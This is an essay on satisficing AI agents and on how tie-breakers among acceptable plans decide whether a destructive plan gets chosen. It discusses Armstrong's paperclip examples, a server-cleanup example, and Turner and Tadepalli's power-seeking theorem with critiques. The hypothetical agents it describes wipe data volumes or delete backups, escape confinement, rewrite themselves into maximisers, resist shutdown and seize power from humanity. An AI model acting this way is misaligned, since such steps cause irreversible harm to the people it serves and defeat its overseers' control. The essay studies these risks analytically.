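# Arbitrary choice among acceptable plans and the hidden tie-breakers that decide it

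## What does a "good enough" goal leave undecided, and what decides it?

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough without checking whether a better one exists. The idea comes from economics and psychology, where it describes how people with limited time and knowledge make choices. AI safety researchers took it up because an agent that pursues its goal as far as it can may do great damage along the way, and one that stops at "enough" seems less dangerous.

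A "good enough" goal usually leaves undecided which of many plans the agent will carry out. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for acting, that an agent could carry out, and it counts as good enough if its expected success meets a threshold. The plans that meet the threshold form the acceptable set, and the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer one of them to another. The tie-breaker is whatever determines which one the agent carries out, such as a random draw or the order in which the agent happened to consider the plans. Some acceptable plans may be destructive, meaning that they do serious, hard-to-reverse harm that is not counted as part of the goal, in which case the tie-breaker decides whether that harm happens.

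### Simon's satisfactory pay-offs

The modern idea goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon wanted to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his alternatives, can rank every outcome and computes the best course. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed instead a pay-off with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A man selling his house, for example, might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Psychologists call such a boundary an aspiration level. The procedure is now usually called "satisficing", though the verb "satisfice" does not occur in the paper.

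In this procedure, the decision-maker first finds a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. A chess player using this method looks for a move that leads to clearly won positions whatever the opponent does, so he does not need to grade positions on a fine scale. Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two middle-game positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, and it cut the lines of play to fewer than 100.

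Simon acknowledged that the procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory action exists, or that only one does. To determine which of several satisfactory actions a person selects, he added a rule. People often examine alternatives one after another, so the theorist may assume they select the first satisfactory one. This rule does not help much in chess. A player who finds a forced mate plays it without worrying whether another move also forces mate, and an observer can hardly predict which mate he will find because, as Simon put it, "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined". The house sale is easier to predict, since offers arrive in a definite sequence and the seller takes the first that meets his price.

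Search order, the order in which an agent considers plans, is therefore already a tie-breaker in the founding paper. That order is hidden in the player's head in the chess game and set by outside events in the house sale. Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Search and Satisficing*, illustrate the rule with a buyer who lists the features a car must have, then looks at the cars on a lot one by one and buys the first that has them. Two buyers with identical lists who start from opposite ends of the lot may well buy different cars.

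Simon also described a process that shrinks the acceptable set over time. People raise their aspiration level when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. As a result, satisfactory solutions exist but are few, a state he called "near-uniqueness". An artificial agent with a fixed threshold doesn't adjust this way unless a designer builds that in, so every plan that meets the threshold stays acceptable, even if there are a thousand.

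Human satisficers also differ from artificial ones in having other preferences that can break a tie. Tenenbaum (2015), in *Acting and satisficing*, points out that a seller may sensibly accept $150,000 for a house although waiting would probably bring more. But if she had written offers of $150,000 and $160,000, taking the lower one would be obviously irrational, other things being equal. One explanation is that she settles for less only on price, and that accepting the first decent offer serves her wishes as a whole, which include peace of mind and having her evenings back.

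Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, sharpens the distinction with two characters. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get, but sometimes takes less because of another concern, such as not violating someone's rights. Suzy takes less because she only wants what is good enough. Tucker thinks nearly every published defence of satisficing is a defence of Mary. The satisficer that AI researchers discuss resembles Suzy, but with only one aim. This matters for the intuition that satisficers are modest, because a modest person is mostly harmless thanks to the many other things she cares about, and a bare threshold includes none of them.

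Satisficing rules also differ in how much they settle. As Tenenbaum notes, most permit any option above the threshold without requiring a particular one. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a rule that requires the agent to take, roughly, the first option above the threshold. The order of the options then serves as the tie-breaker, as it did for Simon.

### Three agents under one name

Decision theorists use expected utility to compare artificial agents exactly. They give each outcome a number, its utility, that grades how well it serves the goal. A plan's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximiser looks for the plan with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches the threshold. People often mistake a third kind of agent for a satisficer. It maximises expected utility,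 but its utility stops rising at a cap.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent that wants an average of at least nine paperclips, and argues that it might turn itself into a maximiser. A 90% chance of building ten paperclips satisfies the agent, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A commenter on the post pointed out that a threshold on the average behaves very differently from a cap on the outcome. The commenter's example was a gamble with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which also meets the target because its average is ten. The table compares that gamble with three simpler plans.

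| Plan | Expected paperclips | Satisficer, threshold 9 | Expected value if each outcome counts for at most 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | accepts | 9 |
| Twenty for certain | 20 | accepts | 9 |
| Ten with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 9 | accepts | 8.1 |
| 10¹⁰¹ with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | accepts | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

An ordinary maximiser takes the certain twenty. The capped maximiser rejects both gambles. The satisficer accepts all four plans, including one that will almost surely produce nothing whatever, since the average is all that it checks. (Simon's original decision-maker is stricter than this satisficer. He wants every possible outcome to be satisfactory, and would turn both gambles down.)

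The capped maximiser's tie between nine and twenty in the table depends on both outcomes being certain. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, describes an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting one car would not make success completely certain, and the agent ranks a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 above one that succeeds with probability 0.999. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, the agent prefers to do that. Armstrong's version of the same worry is an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has. A capped maximiser therefore seldom needs a tie-breaker, because tiny differences in probability determine which plan it prefers, and that plan may well be extreme.

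If the pink-car agent accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success, it can now paint one car and stop. But as the wiki entry explains, the threshold doesn't rule out extreme plans. Filling the galaxy with pink cars has a 0.99999999 chance of success, so it remains acceptable too.

A commenter on Armstrong's post remarked that maximisers face ties too, and got the reply that exact ties among a maximiser's strategies are rare in the real world. The reply is right, because a maximiser is undecided only when two plans share the very highest expected utility, while a satisficer can be undecided whenever two plans clear its threshold. If the threshold is well below what the best plan can achieve, millions of plans may clear it. Another commenter concluded that an agent with two acceptable options "will need some sort of tie-breaker".

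### The button and the cream cheese

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2015 with an example that shows the gap clearly. An agent's utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips it builds. It also gets an extra exponential reward after 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips, that reward changes after 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and after 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ the agent gets some credit for the number of human frowns. The agent is a satisficer with an expected utility threshold of 0.5. In one minute it can press a button that creates a single paperclip.

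One paperclip is worth 1, which is more than 0.5, so pressing the button is enough and the elaborate clauses never apply. A reader expects the agent to press the button and stop.

The agent may press the button, but it has a minute in which to act, and Armstrong listed other things it could do in that time. It could turn itself into a maximiser of its own utility, which would press the button too. It could also turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything else, because for any goal v, he observed, either an agent that maximises v or one that maximises its opposite will generally end up pressing the button, so about one in each such pair qualifies. The agent could escape its confinement, send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. It could rewrite itself as a machine that only presses buttons. It could write a giant piece of Harry Potter fan fiction,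 force people on Reddit to think up creative ways of pressing the button, and carry out the best of them.

Each of these plans ends with a paperclip, so each meets the 0.5 threshold. Armstrong concluded that the main trouble with satisficers is that their behaviour is underdefined. The threshold does not limit an agent to the minimum required, although people picture satisficers that way. A designer who wants that limit has to add it.

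The cream cheese takes effort and gains nothing, but that gives the agent a reason to skip it only if its goal counts effort. If effort lowers the agent's utility, the designer has given it a richer goal, in which it weighs paperclips against effort. If effort does not enter the goal, the agent may well still favor easy plans because of how it searches. That preference would then be the tie-breaker, and the agent's mildness would depend entirely on it.

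The example lists plans that qualify, but it does not show that a satisficer is likely to choose any of the wild ones. Even if many wild plans qualify, the agent could still press the button every time.

### Picking without a reason

Philosophers long ago described the same gap with Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands exactly midway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to go to either. People and animals do not starve in this way. "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, named what they do instead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes its definition in *Picking vs. Choosing*. People choose among options when their selection is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", and they pick when their preferences are symmetrical. Sunstein thinks people pick often, in grocery shops, online and even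 in the voting booth, and that picking has the advantage of being easier and simpler.

A satisficer picks among acceptable plans even when it can see differences between them. It may know that one plan has an expected utility of 0.96 and another 0.99, but if both are above its threshold, the difference gives it no reason to prefer the second. Peter Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from selection by formal lottery, such as a coin toss, and from acting on a hunch or brute desire. Someone who tosses a coin has adopted a procedure with known odds, but when someone just takes one of several tins, the odds depend on their habits.

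Choices among equally good options can be lopsided. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked directly whether position might have mattered.

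The two psychologists found this by accident while trying, without success, to influence choices through the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers carry over a habit of holding off on the things they see first. They also acknowledged that some people who denied the role of position may have suspected it but kept quiet so as not to look silly. The study is therefore better evidence that a stable tie-breaker exists than that nobody could have noticed it.

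The tie-breaker may not always be "take the right-hand one". *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, cites a later paper on the stockings, with percentages of 12, 17, 31 and 40 from left to right, and then reviews studies that disagree about direction. A supermarket study in southern California found that when identical products stood in three rows, shoppers took 52% of items from the middle row, where chance would give a third. In Japanese supermarkets, Nakajima and colleagues found that shoppers took the most from the right-hand row instead. With four rows, shoppers took 127, 143, 165 and 181 items from left to right.

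An earlier experiment by Nakajima, described in the same article, comes closer to identifying a mechanism. Students picked household goods in a mock shop, where each shelf held four identical objects. They wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, meant to steer them into using one hand without their knowing it. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row and 8% from the left-most. Those who used the left hand took 7% and 63%, respectively. The shoppers had no preference among the identical objects, so their choices depended largely on which hand the cuff led them to use.

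The experiments with stockings and scissors bear on how far to trust an agent's account of itself, because the passers-by gave reasons for their picks that did not mention what had influenced them. The choices were harmless, so the experiments are not evidence on whether artificial agents lean toward dangerous plans.

### What can break the tie

For an artificial agent the candidates are fairly easy to list, because each corresponds to something in its construction.

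- A random draw, in which the program collects the acceptable plans and gives each the same chance.
- Search order, where the program tests plans one by one and carries out the first that passes.
- Cost, if the program ranks acceptable plans by time, effort or money although the goal mentions none of these.
- A simplicity bias, that is, a tendency to favour whatever has a short description.
- The generator, the process that proposes plans in the first place and gives each some probability of coming up. A language model trained on human text is a generator in this sense, and its habits are those it acquired in training.
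- The score itself. A program that has already computed every plan's expected utility can easily return the highest, and its owner then has a maximiser with a satisficer's label.
- A second criterion that a designer has written down on purpose, such as a preference for plans that someone can undo.

Several tie-breakers usually operate together. A generator produces candidate plans, a search order determines when each is examined, and a random seed affects both. Simon anticipated part of this when he distinguished all the alternatives open to a person from the smaller set that the person considers. An alternative outside that smaller set cannot be chosen, however good it is.

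The combination of a generator and a threshold is simple enough to calculate. Let the generator propose plans independently, and write q(X) for the probability that a single proposal is of kind X. The agent tests each proposal, discards it if it falls short of the threshold, and carries out the first that passes. For the agent to carry out a destructive plan on the nth proposal, the first n − 1 proposals must all fail and the nth must be both acceptable and destructive. The probability of that is

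(1 − q(acceptable))ⁿ⁻¹ × q(acceptable and destructive).

Adding this up over every n gives a geometric series, whose sum is

P(destructive) = q(acceptable and destructive) / q(acceptable).

The risk is the fraction of the generator's acceptable proposals that are destructive. Unacceptable proposals don't change this risk, but they lengthen the search, which takes 1/q(acceptable) proposals on average. If the agent gives up and does nothing after N unacceptable proposals, the risk is the same fraction multiplied by the chance of finding an acceptable proposal within N tries, 1 − (1 − q(acceptable))ᴺ.

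The same formula still describes the first acceptable plan if the generator never repeats a rejected plan and spreads its probability over the remaining plans in their old proportions. The formula no longer holds when a failed proposal shapes the next one, as when an agent keeps making a rejected plan more drastic until it passes.

In this invented example, an agent has to free 10 GB on a server, and its test checks only whether the space is available. Six plans pass the test. The weights in the last column, also invented, represent how often an experienced administrator might choose each plan.

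| Plan | Destructive? | Weight in ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache | no | 0.45 |
| Remove old logs | no | 0.30 |
| Compress archives | no | 0.15 |
| Add a disk | no | 0.06 |
| Delete the backups | yes | 0.03 |
| Wipe the data volume | yes | 0.01 |

Two of the six plans are destructive, so a uniform random pick does serious damage with probability 1/3. If the agent instead takes the plan with the fewest commands, and wiping the volume is the only plan that takes a single command, it wipes the volume every time. If a generator proposes plans with the weights in the table, the risk is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. Search order can produce a risk of 0 or 1. An agent that goes through the plans alphabetically adds a disk, and one that goes through them in reverse wipes the volume.

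The goal, the threshold and the acceptable set are the same in all these cases, yet the risk of a destructive plan ranges from zero to certainty depending on the tie-breaker. A tie-breaker leans toward destructive plans if it picks them more often than their share of the acceptable set, which is a third here, and away from them if it picks them less often. The fewest-commands rule leans heavily toward them. Ordinary practice leans away, with about an eighth of the risk of a uniform random pick. A maximiser told to free as much space as possible would have no tie to break. It would wipe the volume, delete the backups and keep adding disks.

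A 0.04 risk of a destructive choice is still large for a job an agent does often. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such choice passes one half at the seventeenth run and is about 98% after a hundred.

The risk of a destructive plan also depends on the task. Suppose the demand rises from 10 GB to 500 GB, and clearing the cache, removing logs and compressing archives no longer free enough space. Three plans remain: adding a disk, with weight 0.06, and the two destructive ones, with a combined weight of 0.04. The formula now gives 0.04/0.10, or 0.4. The generator proposes destructive plans as rarely as before, but the risk is ten times higher because most of the harmless plans no longer meet the goal.

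## What happens if the agent picks at random among acceptable plans?

A uniform random pick favors no plan, so the chance of choosing a destructive one equals the share of destructive plans in the acceptable set. In the server example, this gave a 1/3 risk of serious damage. The main theorem about random picking therefore concerns how the acceptable set changes when the goal changes.

### Turner's satisficing function

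The random pick has an exact definition in the work of two computer scientists at Oregon State University. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, write C for the set of options open to an agent, X for any part of that set, u for the agent's utility function and t for its threshold. The probability that the agent picks something from X is

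Suppose an agent picks uniformly at random among the options in C whose expected utility under u is at least t. The probability that it picks an option in X, written Satisfice_t(X, C | u), is the number of options in X that meet this threshold divided by the number in C that do.

If no option reaches the threshold, the value is 0. An option is an "outcome lottery", a probability distribution over final outcomes. The simplest kind comes from a plan that leads to one outcome for certain. Two plans that produce the same lottery count as one option.

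Turner and Tadepalli's running example is Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and avoids deadly ghosts. In their example, the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. The three utilities are 10, 5 and 0, and the threshold is 3. Turner and Tadepalli consider all six ways of assigning these utilities to the outcomes. Each reassignment is a permutation of the utility function.

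| Utility of ghost | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Chance of ghost | Chance of fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The satisficer strictly favours the fruit under two of the six permutations, is even under four, and never favours the ghost. (The caption to the original table gives two-thirds as the share with a strict preference for fruit. That is correct for the maximiser and the two other rules in the same table, but the satisficer's own entries give one third.)

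At a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 is acceptable, so the satisficer behaves like a maximiser, choosing fruit under four permutations and the ghost under two. At a threshold of 0, every outcome is acceptable, and the chance of fruit is 2/3 under all six. At both thresholds, the chance of fruit averages 2/3 over the six permutations because two of the three outcomes are fruit.

The table therefore supports a claim about a family of goals, but it does not show that a satisficer with one particular goal will probably avoid the ghost, because under four of the six goals the agent walks into the ghost half the time.

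### Why the larger set tends to win

The general result requires a way to compare sets of options. A swap is a relabelling that exchanges some pairs of outcomes and leaves the rest alone. A set B contains n copies of a set A if there are n swaps that each turn A into a part of B without moving the copies made by the other swaps. In Pac-Man, swapping the ghost with the cherry turns {ghost} into {cherry}, and swapping the ghost with the apple turns it into {apple}, so the fruit set contains two copies of the ghost set. Each swap must also leave the agent's full set of options unchanged as a whole.

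Turner and Tadepalli proved that, under these conditions, a satisficer with any threshold has the following property for any utility function: the permutations of that function that make the agent more likely to pick from B are at least n times as numerous as those that make it more likely to pick from A. Permutations that make the two equally likely count for neither side. At a threshold of 3 in Pac-Man, the inequality is 2 ≥ 2 × 0, which is true but not very informative, since four of the six permutations are ties.

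The proof rests on one move. Suppose that under some goal the satisficer is more likely to pick from A than from B. Exchange the utilities of A's outcomes with those of one copy of A inside B. A satisficer responds only to utilities, so the copy now has the chance that A had, and A has the chance that the copy had. Writing "old" and "new" for the goal before and after the exchange, and P for the probability of a pick from each set,

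new P(B) ≥ new P(copy) = old P(A) > old P(B) ≥ old P(copy) = new P(A).

The agent now favours B. With n copies there are n such exchanges, so each goal that favours A leads to n goals that favour B.

The count would fail if two different exchanges could lead to the same new goal. Suppose exchange 1, applied to a goal u′, and exchange 2, applied to a goal u″, gave the same result, where u′ and u″ both favour A. Under the new goal, copy 2 is as likely as A was under u″. Exchange 1 leaves copy 2 alone, so copy 2 is also as likely as it was under u′, which is less likely than A was under u′. Hence A was less likely under u″ than under u′. The same argument with the roles reversed gives the opposite inequality, so the two exchanges cannot lead to the same goal.

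If B has more options than A but contains no copy of A, the satisficer can still choose A under most permutations of the utilities. Suppose A holds one sure outcome and B holds two gambles between the other two outcomes, one at odds of 30 to 70 and one at 70 to 30. B contains no copy of A, because relabelling outcomes cannot turn a sure thing into a gamble. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0 and a threshold of 8, the gambles pass only when their two outcomes have the utilities 10 and 9. That happens in two of the six permutations, and in the other four the satisficer always takes the sure outcome.

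### From more options to more harm

Turner and Tadepalli interpret the larger set as the one that takes power to reach. Pac-Man must stay alive to reach the fruit, and once dead he has no choices left. They define a policy as power-seeking when it leads to states from which an agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions. They apply this idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more final screens are possible after leaving the first room than after staying in it, because each new room adds screens, scores and combinations of items. An agent that picks a possible final screen at random will therefore almost always have to leave the first room.

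The theorem does not involve harm, so a conclusion about destructive plans also requires the premise that destructive outcomes make up a large part of what power makes possible. Suppose 1,000 outcomes are acceptable and 900 of them require the agent to gain some kind of power. A uniform random pick has a 90% chance of being one of those 900. If nine of the 900 are destructive, and none of the other 100 is, the risk of destruction is 0.9%. If 600 are destructive, it is 60%. The theorem applies equally well in both cases.

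The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point about several such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), calling the problem "premise shifting". The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on the claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems most directly support the claim that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down. His main target is an earlier theorem of Turner's about maximisers, but the same gap exists for satisficers.

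The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the premise is plausible as a general rule. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he observes that a future without people might contain fewer choices for an AI, because other agents tend to force decisions. He also notes that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

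Turner and Tadepalli speculate that capable agents with unaligned goals would take power from humanity, but say their results do not prove that anyone will build such agents. They also note that some power-seeking is welcome, such as when a mapping robot avoids deactivation so it can keep working.

### What counts as one plan

A uniform pick gives every item on a list an equal chance, so its effect depends on what the items are. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first actions. If only climbing down the ladder avoids death, an agent that picks its first action at random dies with probability 4/5. An agent that picks a final outcome at random, then does whatever leads there, will almost certainly climb down, because many more outcomes require survival. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving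 to a random destination.

So far, each of the six plans in the server example has counted once. An agent that writes out sequences of commands would count sequences instead. Suppose that some plans take several commands, which can be run in any order, and that the agent considers only sequences that carry out one plan and nothing else.

| Plan | Destructive? | Commands | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
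| Clear the cache | no | 1 | 1 |
| Remove old logs | no | 4, one per file | 24 |
| Compress archives | no | 2, one per archive | 2 |
| Add a disk | no | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the backups | yes | 3, one per file | 6 |
| Wipe the data volume | yes | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the 35 sequences are destructive, so a uniform pick over sequences does damage with probability 0.2 instead of 1/3. If the server kept its old logs in two files instead of four, there would be only 13 sequences and the probability would rise to 7/13, about 0.54, even though the number of log files doesn't affect how much harm any plan does. Allowing idle commands would also change the probability, because plans of different lengths have different numbers of places to put them.

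A designer who asks for a uniform pick therefore hasn't specified a tie-breaker until they say what the pick is uniform over. Whether the pick is biased also depends on the baseline, since a pick that is uniform over sequences can favor or disfavor destructive plans relative to a uniform pick from the list of six.

Gallow's cases show the same dependence over time. In one, an agent can either take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are five prizes and the agent can't wait on the last day, there are five complete plans, four of which begin by waiting. An agent that picks among these plans with equal probability waits on the first day with probability 0.8, while one that tosses a fair coin each day waits with probability 0.5.

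In another case, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. If the game stops after three rounds, three of the four possible plans begin with roulette. The agent dies with probability 0.22 if it picks uniformly among whole plans, and with probability 0.13 if it tosses a coin at each round. A tendency toward choices that open up more choices can therefore work against survival, which weakens the argument that an agent with this tendency will try to stay alive.

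Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence on counting. Turner's earlier theorem implies that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, partly because shutdown is a single state among many. Thorstad proposes replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there.

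He thinks defenders of the theorem face an awkward choice. If they say that a sophisticated agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, they can no longer argue from the number of states. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, then designers have an easy remedy for the danger.

The objection applies fully to a satisficer that picks uniformly. Suppose the Pac-Man example counts death by each of eight ghosts as a separate outcome, and the utilities are permuted over all ten outcomes. As long as at least one outcome is always acceptable, the average chance of death rises from 1/3 to 8/10. Pac-Man's situation is the same, but the permutations now include goals that value death by one ghost and not by another, which hardly anyone would design.

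### Whether permuted goals resemble real ones

The theorem treats all permutations of a goal alike, and its n-to-one guarantee can fail if the set of goals considered omits some of them. Real designers choose from a much narrower set. They tend to reward a few recognisable features, such as distance travelled or items collected, and shuffling the values of such a goal among unrelated outcomes seldom produces another natural goal.

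Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward in Montezuma's Revenge that depends only on four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets), so the only permutations are swaps of the items' values. They argue that an algorithm able to explore the neighbouring rooms would stay in the first room for some values, but that swapping the values of the key and the sword would send it out to get the sword. The ratio of value assignments that send it out to those that keep it in is therefore at least one to one, far below the ratio they get by counting every possible screen. An algorithm too weak to leave the first room does not show this tendency.

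They also answer the worry about designers more generally. Their proof relies on what they call retargetability, meaning that people can point a training method at many different tasks. This flexibility makes a method useful, and they expect better methods to have more of it. But it implies only that bad goals are available to a designer, and doesn't show how often designers end up with one.

Thorstad's central complaint about "designer neutrality" is that we want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will actually make. He argues that if choosing a safe goal is hard, someone has to show this, and counting permutations does not. His example is an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most permutations of the correct moral values, helping her is not the best option, but nobody would infer that a reasonably moral agent is likely to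 do one of the other things.

Suppose a satisficer ranks the plans correctly, with helping her across the road at 10, insulting her at 4, mugging her at 1 and murdering her at 0. If its threshold is 3, it picks at random between helping and insulting her. A maximiser with the same ranking helps her, but a satisficer also needs a threshold high enough to exclude every plan one would object to. If the goal concerns only whether she gets across the road, mugging her on the far side may score as well as helping her, and no threshold will separate the two.

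Unlike Thorstad, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that the agent's desires are random. He assumes that no possible world is expected to satisfy the agent better than any other, that the distribution of satisfaction at each world is symmetric around the same average, and that learning how well one world satisfies the agent reveals nothing about how well another does. Under these assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility is exactly as likely to prefer the first of any two acts as the second.

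This is compatible with Turner's theorem, because a larger set of options can be more likely to contain the chosen one even when every option is equally likely. We therefore can't infer much about one specific act, such as wiping a data volume, from the number of alternatives. Gallow does find that agents with random desires are somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve their own desires and, other things being equal, to make choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources or protect their own survival.

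Turner has since become more sceptical about what such theorems reveal about trained systems. The 2022 paper already has a footnote saying that reward does not necessarily become the goal of a system trained on it, because reward is a signal that adjusts the network. In the 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner wrote that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

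He still worries about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by states and the centralisation of power. He sees no good evidence that future language models will become an existential risk without being told to carry out a large-scale task. These views don't affect the mathematics, which holds for any agent that picks uniformly among acceptable options, but they bear on whether a utility function and its permutations describe the systems people train.

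### Rules that ignore everything except expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli proved the theorem for the uniform pick and every other rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options. These rules include maximising, choosing the worst option, drawing a few options at random and taking the best, and favouring better options without always choosing them. The theorem also covers a quantilizer, which draws at random from the best-scoring slice of a distribution over plans, if that distribution is uniform over outcomes.

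The condition fails for an agent that always goes to the ghost whatever the utilities are, a rule Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn". Many ordinary tie-breakers are partly stubborn. Suppose the Pac-Man satisficer, still with a threshold of 3, checks the outcomes in a fixed order and takes the first acceptable one. If it checks the ghost first, it goes to the ghost under the four permutations that give the ghost a 10 or a 5, and to a fruit under the other two. If it checks both fruits first, it never goes to the ghost, because at least one fruit is always worth 5 or more.

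In both cases, the fruit set still contains two copies of the ghost set, but the proof's central step fails because exchanging the utilities doesn't change the order. A plan generator's habits cause the same problem. An administrator who usually clears the cache still proposes that first even if a change in the goal makes deleting the backups acceptable too, so one has to examine the generator itself to learn which plans it favors.

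## Does taking the first acceptable plan found favour small plans?

When an agent stops at the first acceptable plan, its choice depends on its search order, as it did for Simon's house seller and Dean's car buyer. The philosopher David Schmidtz gives a similar example in *Rationality within Reason* (1992), in which a diner takes the first adequate meal in a cafeteria line.

People who expect satisficers to be modest tend to assume that the modest plans stand at the front of the line.

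### The order of proposals as part of the agent

Armstrong followed the cream cheese example with a post called *Defining a limited satisficer*, in which he tried to spell out what a satisficer that leaves the world mostly alone would have to do. A commenter objected that Armstrong's agent had a goal but no threshold, and proposed that a satisficer has three parts:

- a value function u, which gives each plan x a score u(x);
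- a threshold u₀;
- a proposal sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the order in which the agent considers plans.

The agent carries out the first plan xₖ in the sequence for which u(xₖ) ≥ u₀. A designer who fixes the value function u, the threshold u₀ and the sequence therefore also fixes the choice. The value function and the threshold determine which plans pass, and the sequence alone determines which of those the agent carries out.

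The commenter also suggested some looser versions. The threshold might depend on what the search has found so far, much as Simon's decision-makers lower their aspirations when good options are scarce. Later proposals might depend on how earlier ones scored. The sequence might also involve chance, as it does with the generator that proposes plans by independent draws, and the three parts would then determine a probability for each plan.

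Taking the first acceptable plan may not favour small plans when each proposal improves on the one before. Another commenter on the post listed several ways to build a satisficer, such as running a maximising algorithm and halting it at 90% of the maximum, and remarked that most of them are optimisers with a different stopping condition. They may therefore share the drawbacks of optimisers. Suppose an agent starts with a plan that makes no paperclips and keeps adding whichever step raises output most. If the most productive single step is to take over a factory, the agent adds that step first, and stopping at ten paperclips doesn't remove it.

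### Curtains before satellites

The commenter with the three-part definition called a satisficer "well-behaved" if it considers plans in ascending order of n(x), a measure of a plan's effort and harm to others. For example, an agent that keeps a room at the right level of light would consider adjusting the curtains very early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and a mission to destroy the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get that far.

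If the sequence contains every plan and never decreases in n, the first acceptable plan has the lowest n of all acceptable plans, because any acceptable plan with a lower n would have come earlier. The well-behaved satisficer therefore optimises for smallness, minimising n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ u₀.

Agents satisfice partly to save computation, and sorting all plans by n would lose that saving. The commenter therefore allowed a sequence that only "generally" increases in effort. The risk from this looser ordering depends on how many large plans there are. Suppose an agent has one mild acceptable plan and a thousand destructive ones, and each destructive plan has an independent one in a thousand chance of landing ahead of the mild plan by mistake. The mild plan comes first with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the agent carries out a destructive plan about 63% of the time.

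### When the harmful plan is the cheap one

Sorting plans by effort favours mild ones only if disruptive plans take more effort. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out this unstated assumption and gave a counterexample. If "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" differ only slightly as plans, the satisficer may well choose whichever it finds first. Armstrong agreed and said this was why he wanted to penalise such side effects directly.

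The paperclip case is less alarming if the agent considers plans in order of increasing effort. When every action takes some effort, a plan with a pointless extra step always takes more than the same plan without it, so the agent reaches the shorter plan first. This rules out the cream cheese and any other harm that takes extra work. The agent loses this protection if it builds plans by making small edits to old ones, because the harmless plan and the catastrophic one may be a single edit apart, and the search can reach either first.

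Sorting plans by effort does not protect against harm that saves work. Dumping a paperclip factory's waste water takes one step fewer than filtering it, so an agent that sorts by effort considers dumping first. Likewise, the quickest plan in the server task is to wipe the data volume.

The commenter meant n to count harm as well as effort, but then the designer has to decide how heavily to weigh harm against effort. In the 500 GB version of the server task, suppose that adding a disk takes 60 minutes and does no harm, deleting the backups takes 3 minutes and has a harm score of 10, and wiping the volume takes 1 minute and has a harm score of 100. Let n be the minutes plus w times the harm score, where w is the weight the designer chooses.

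| Weight on harm | Plan the agent considers first |
|---|---|
| w below about 0.02 | wipe the volume |
| w between about 0.02 and 5.7 | delete the backups |
| w above 5.7 | add a disk |

Whatever the weight, the agent minimises "effort and side effects", but it still deletes the backups over a wide middle range of weights. If the harm score omits something, such as the value of one particular file, no weight will help.

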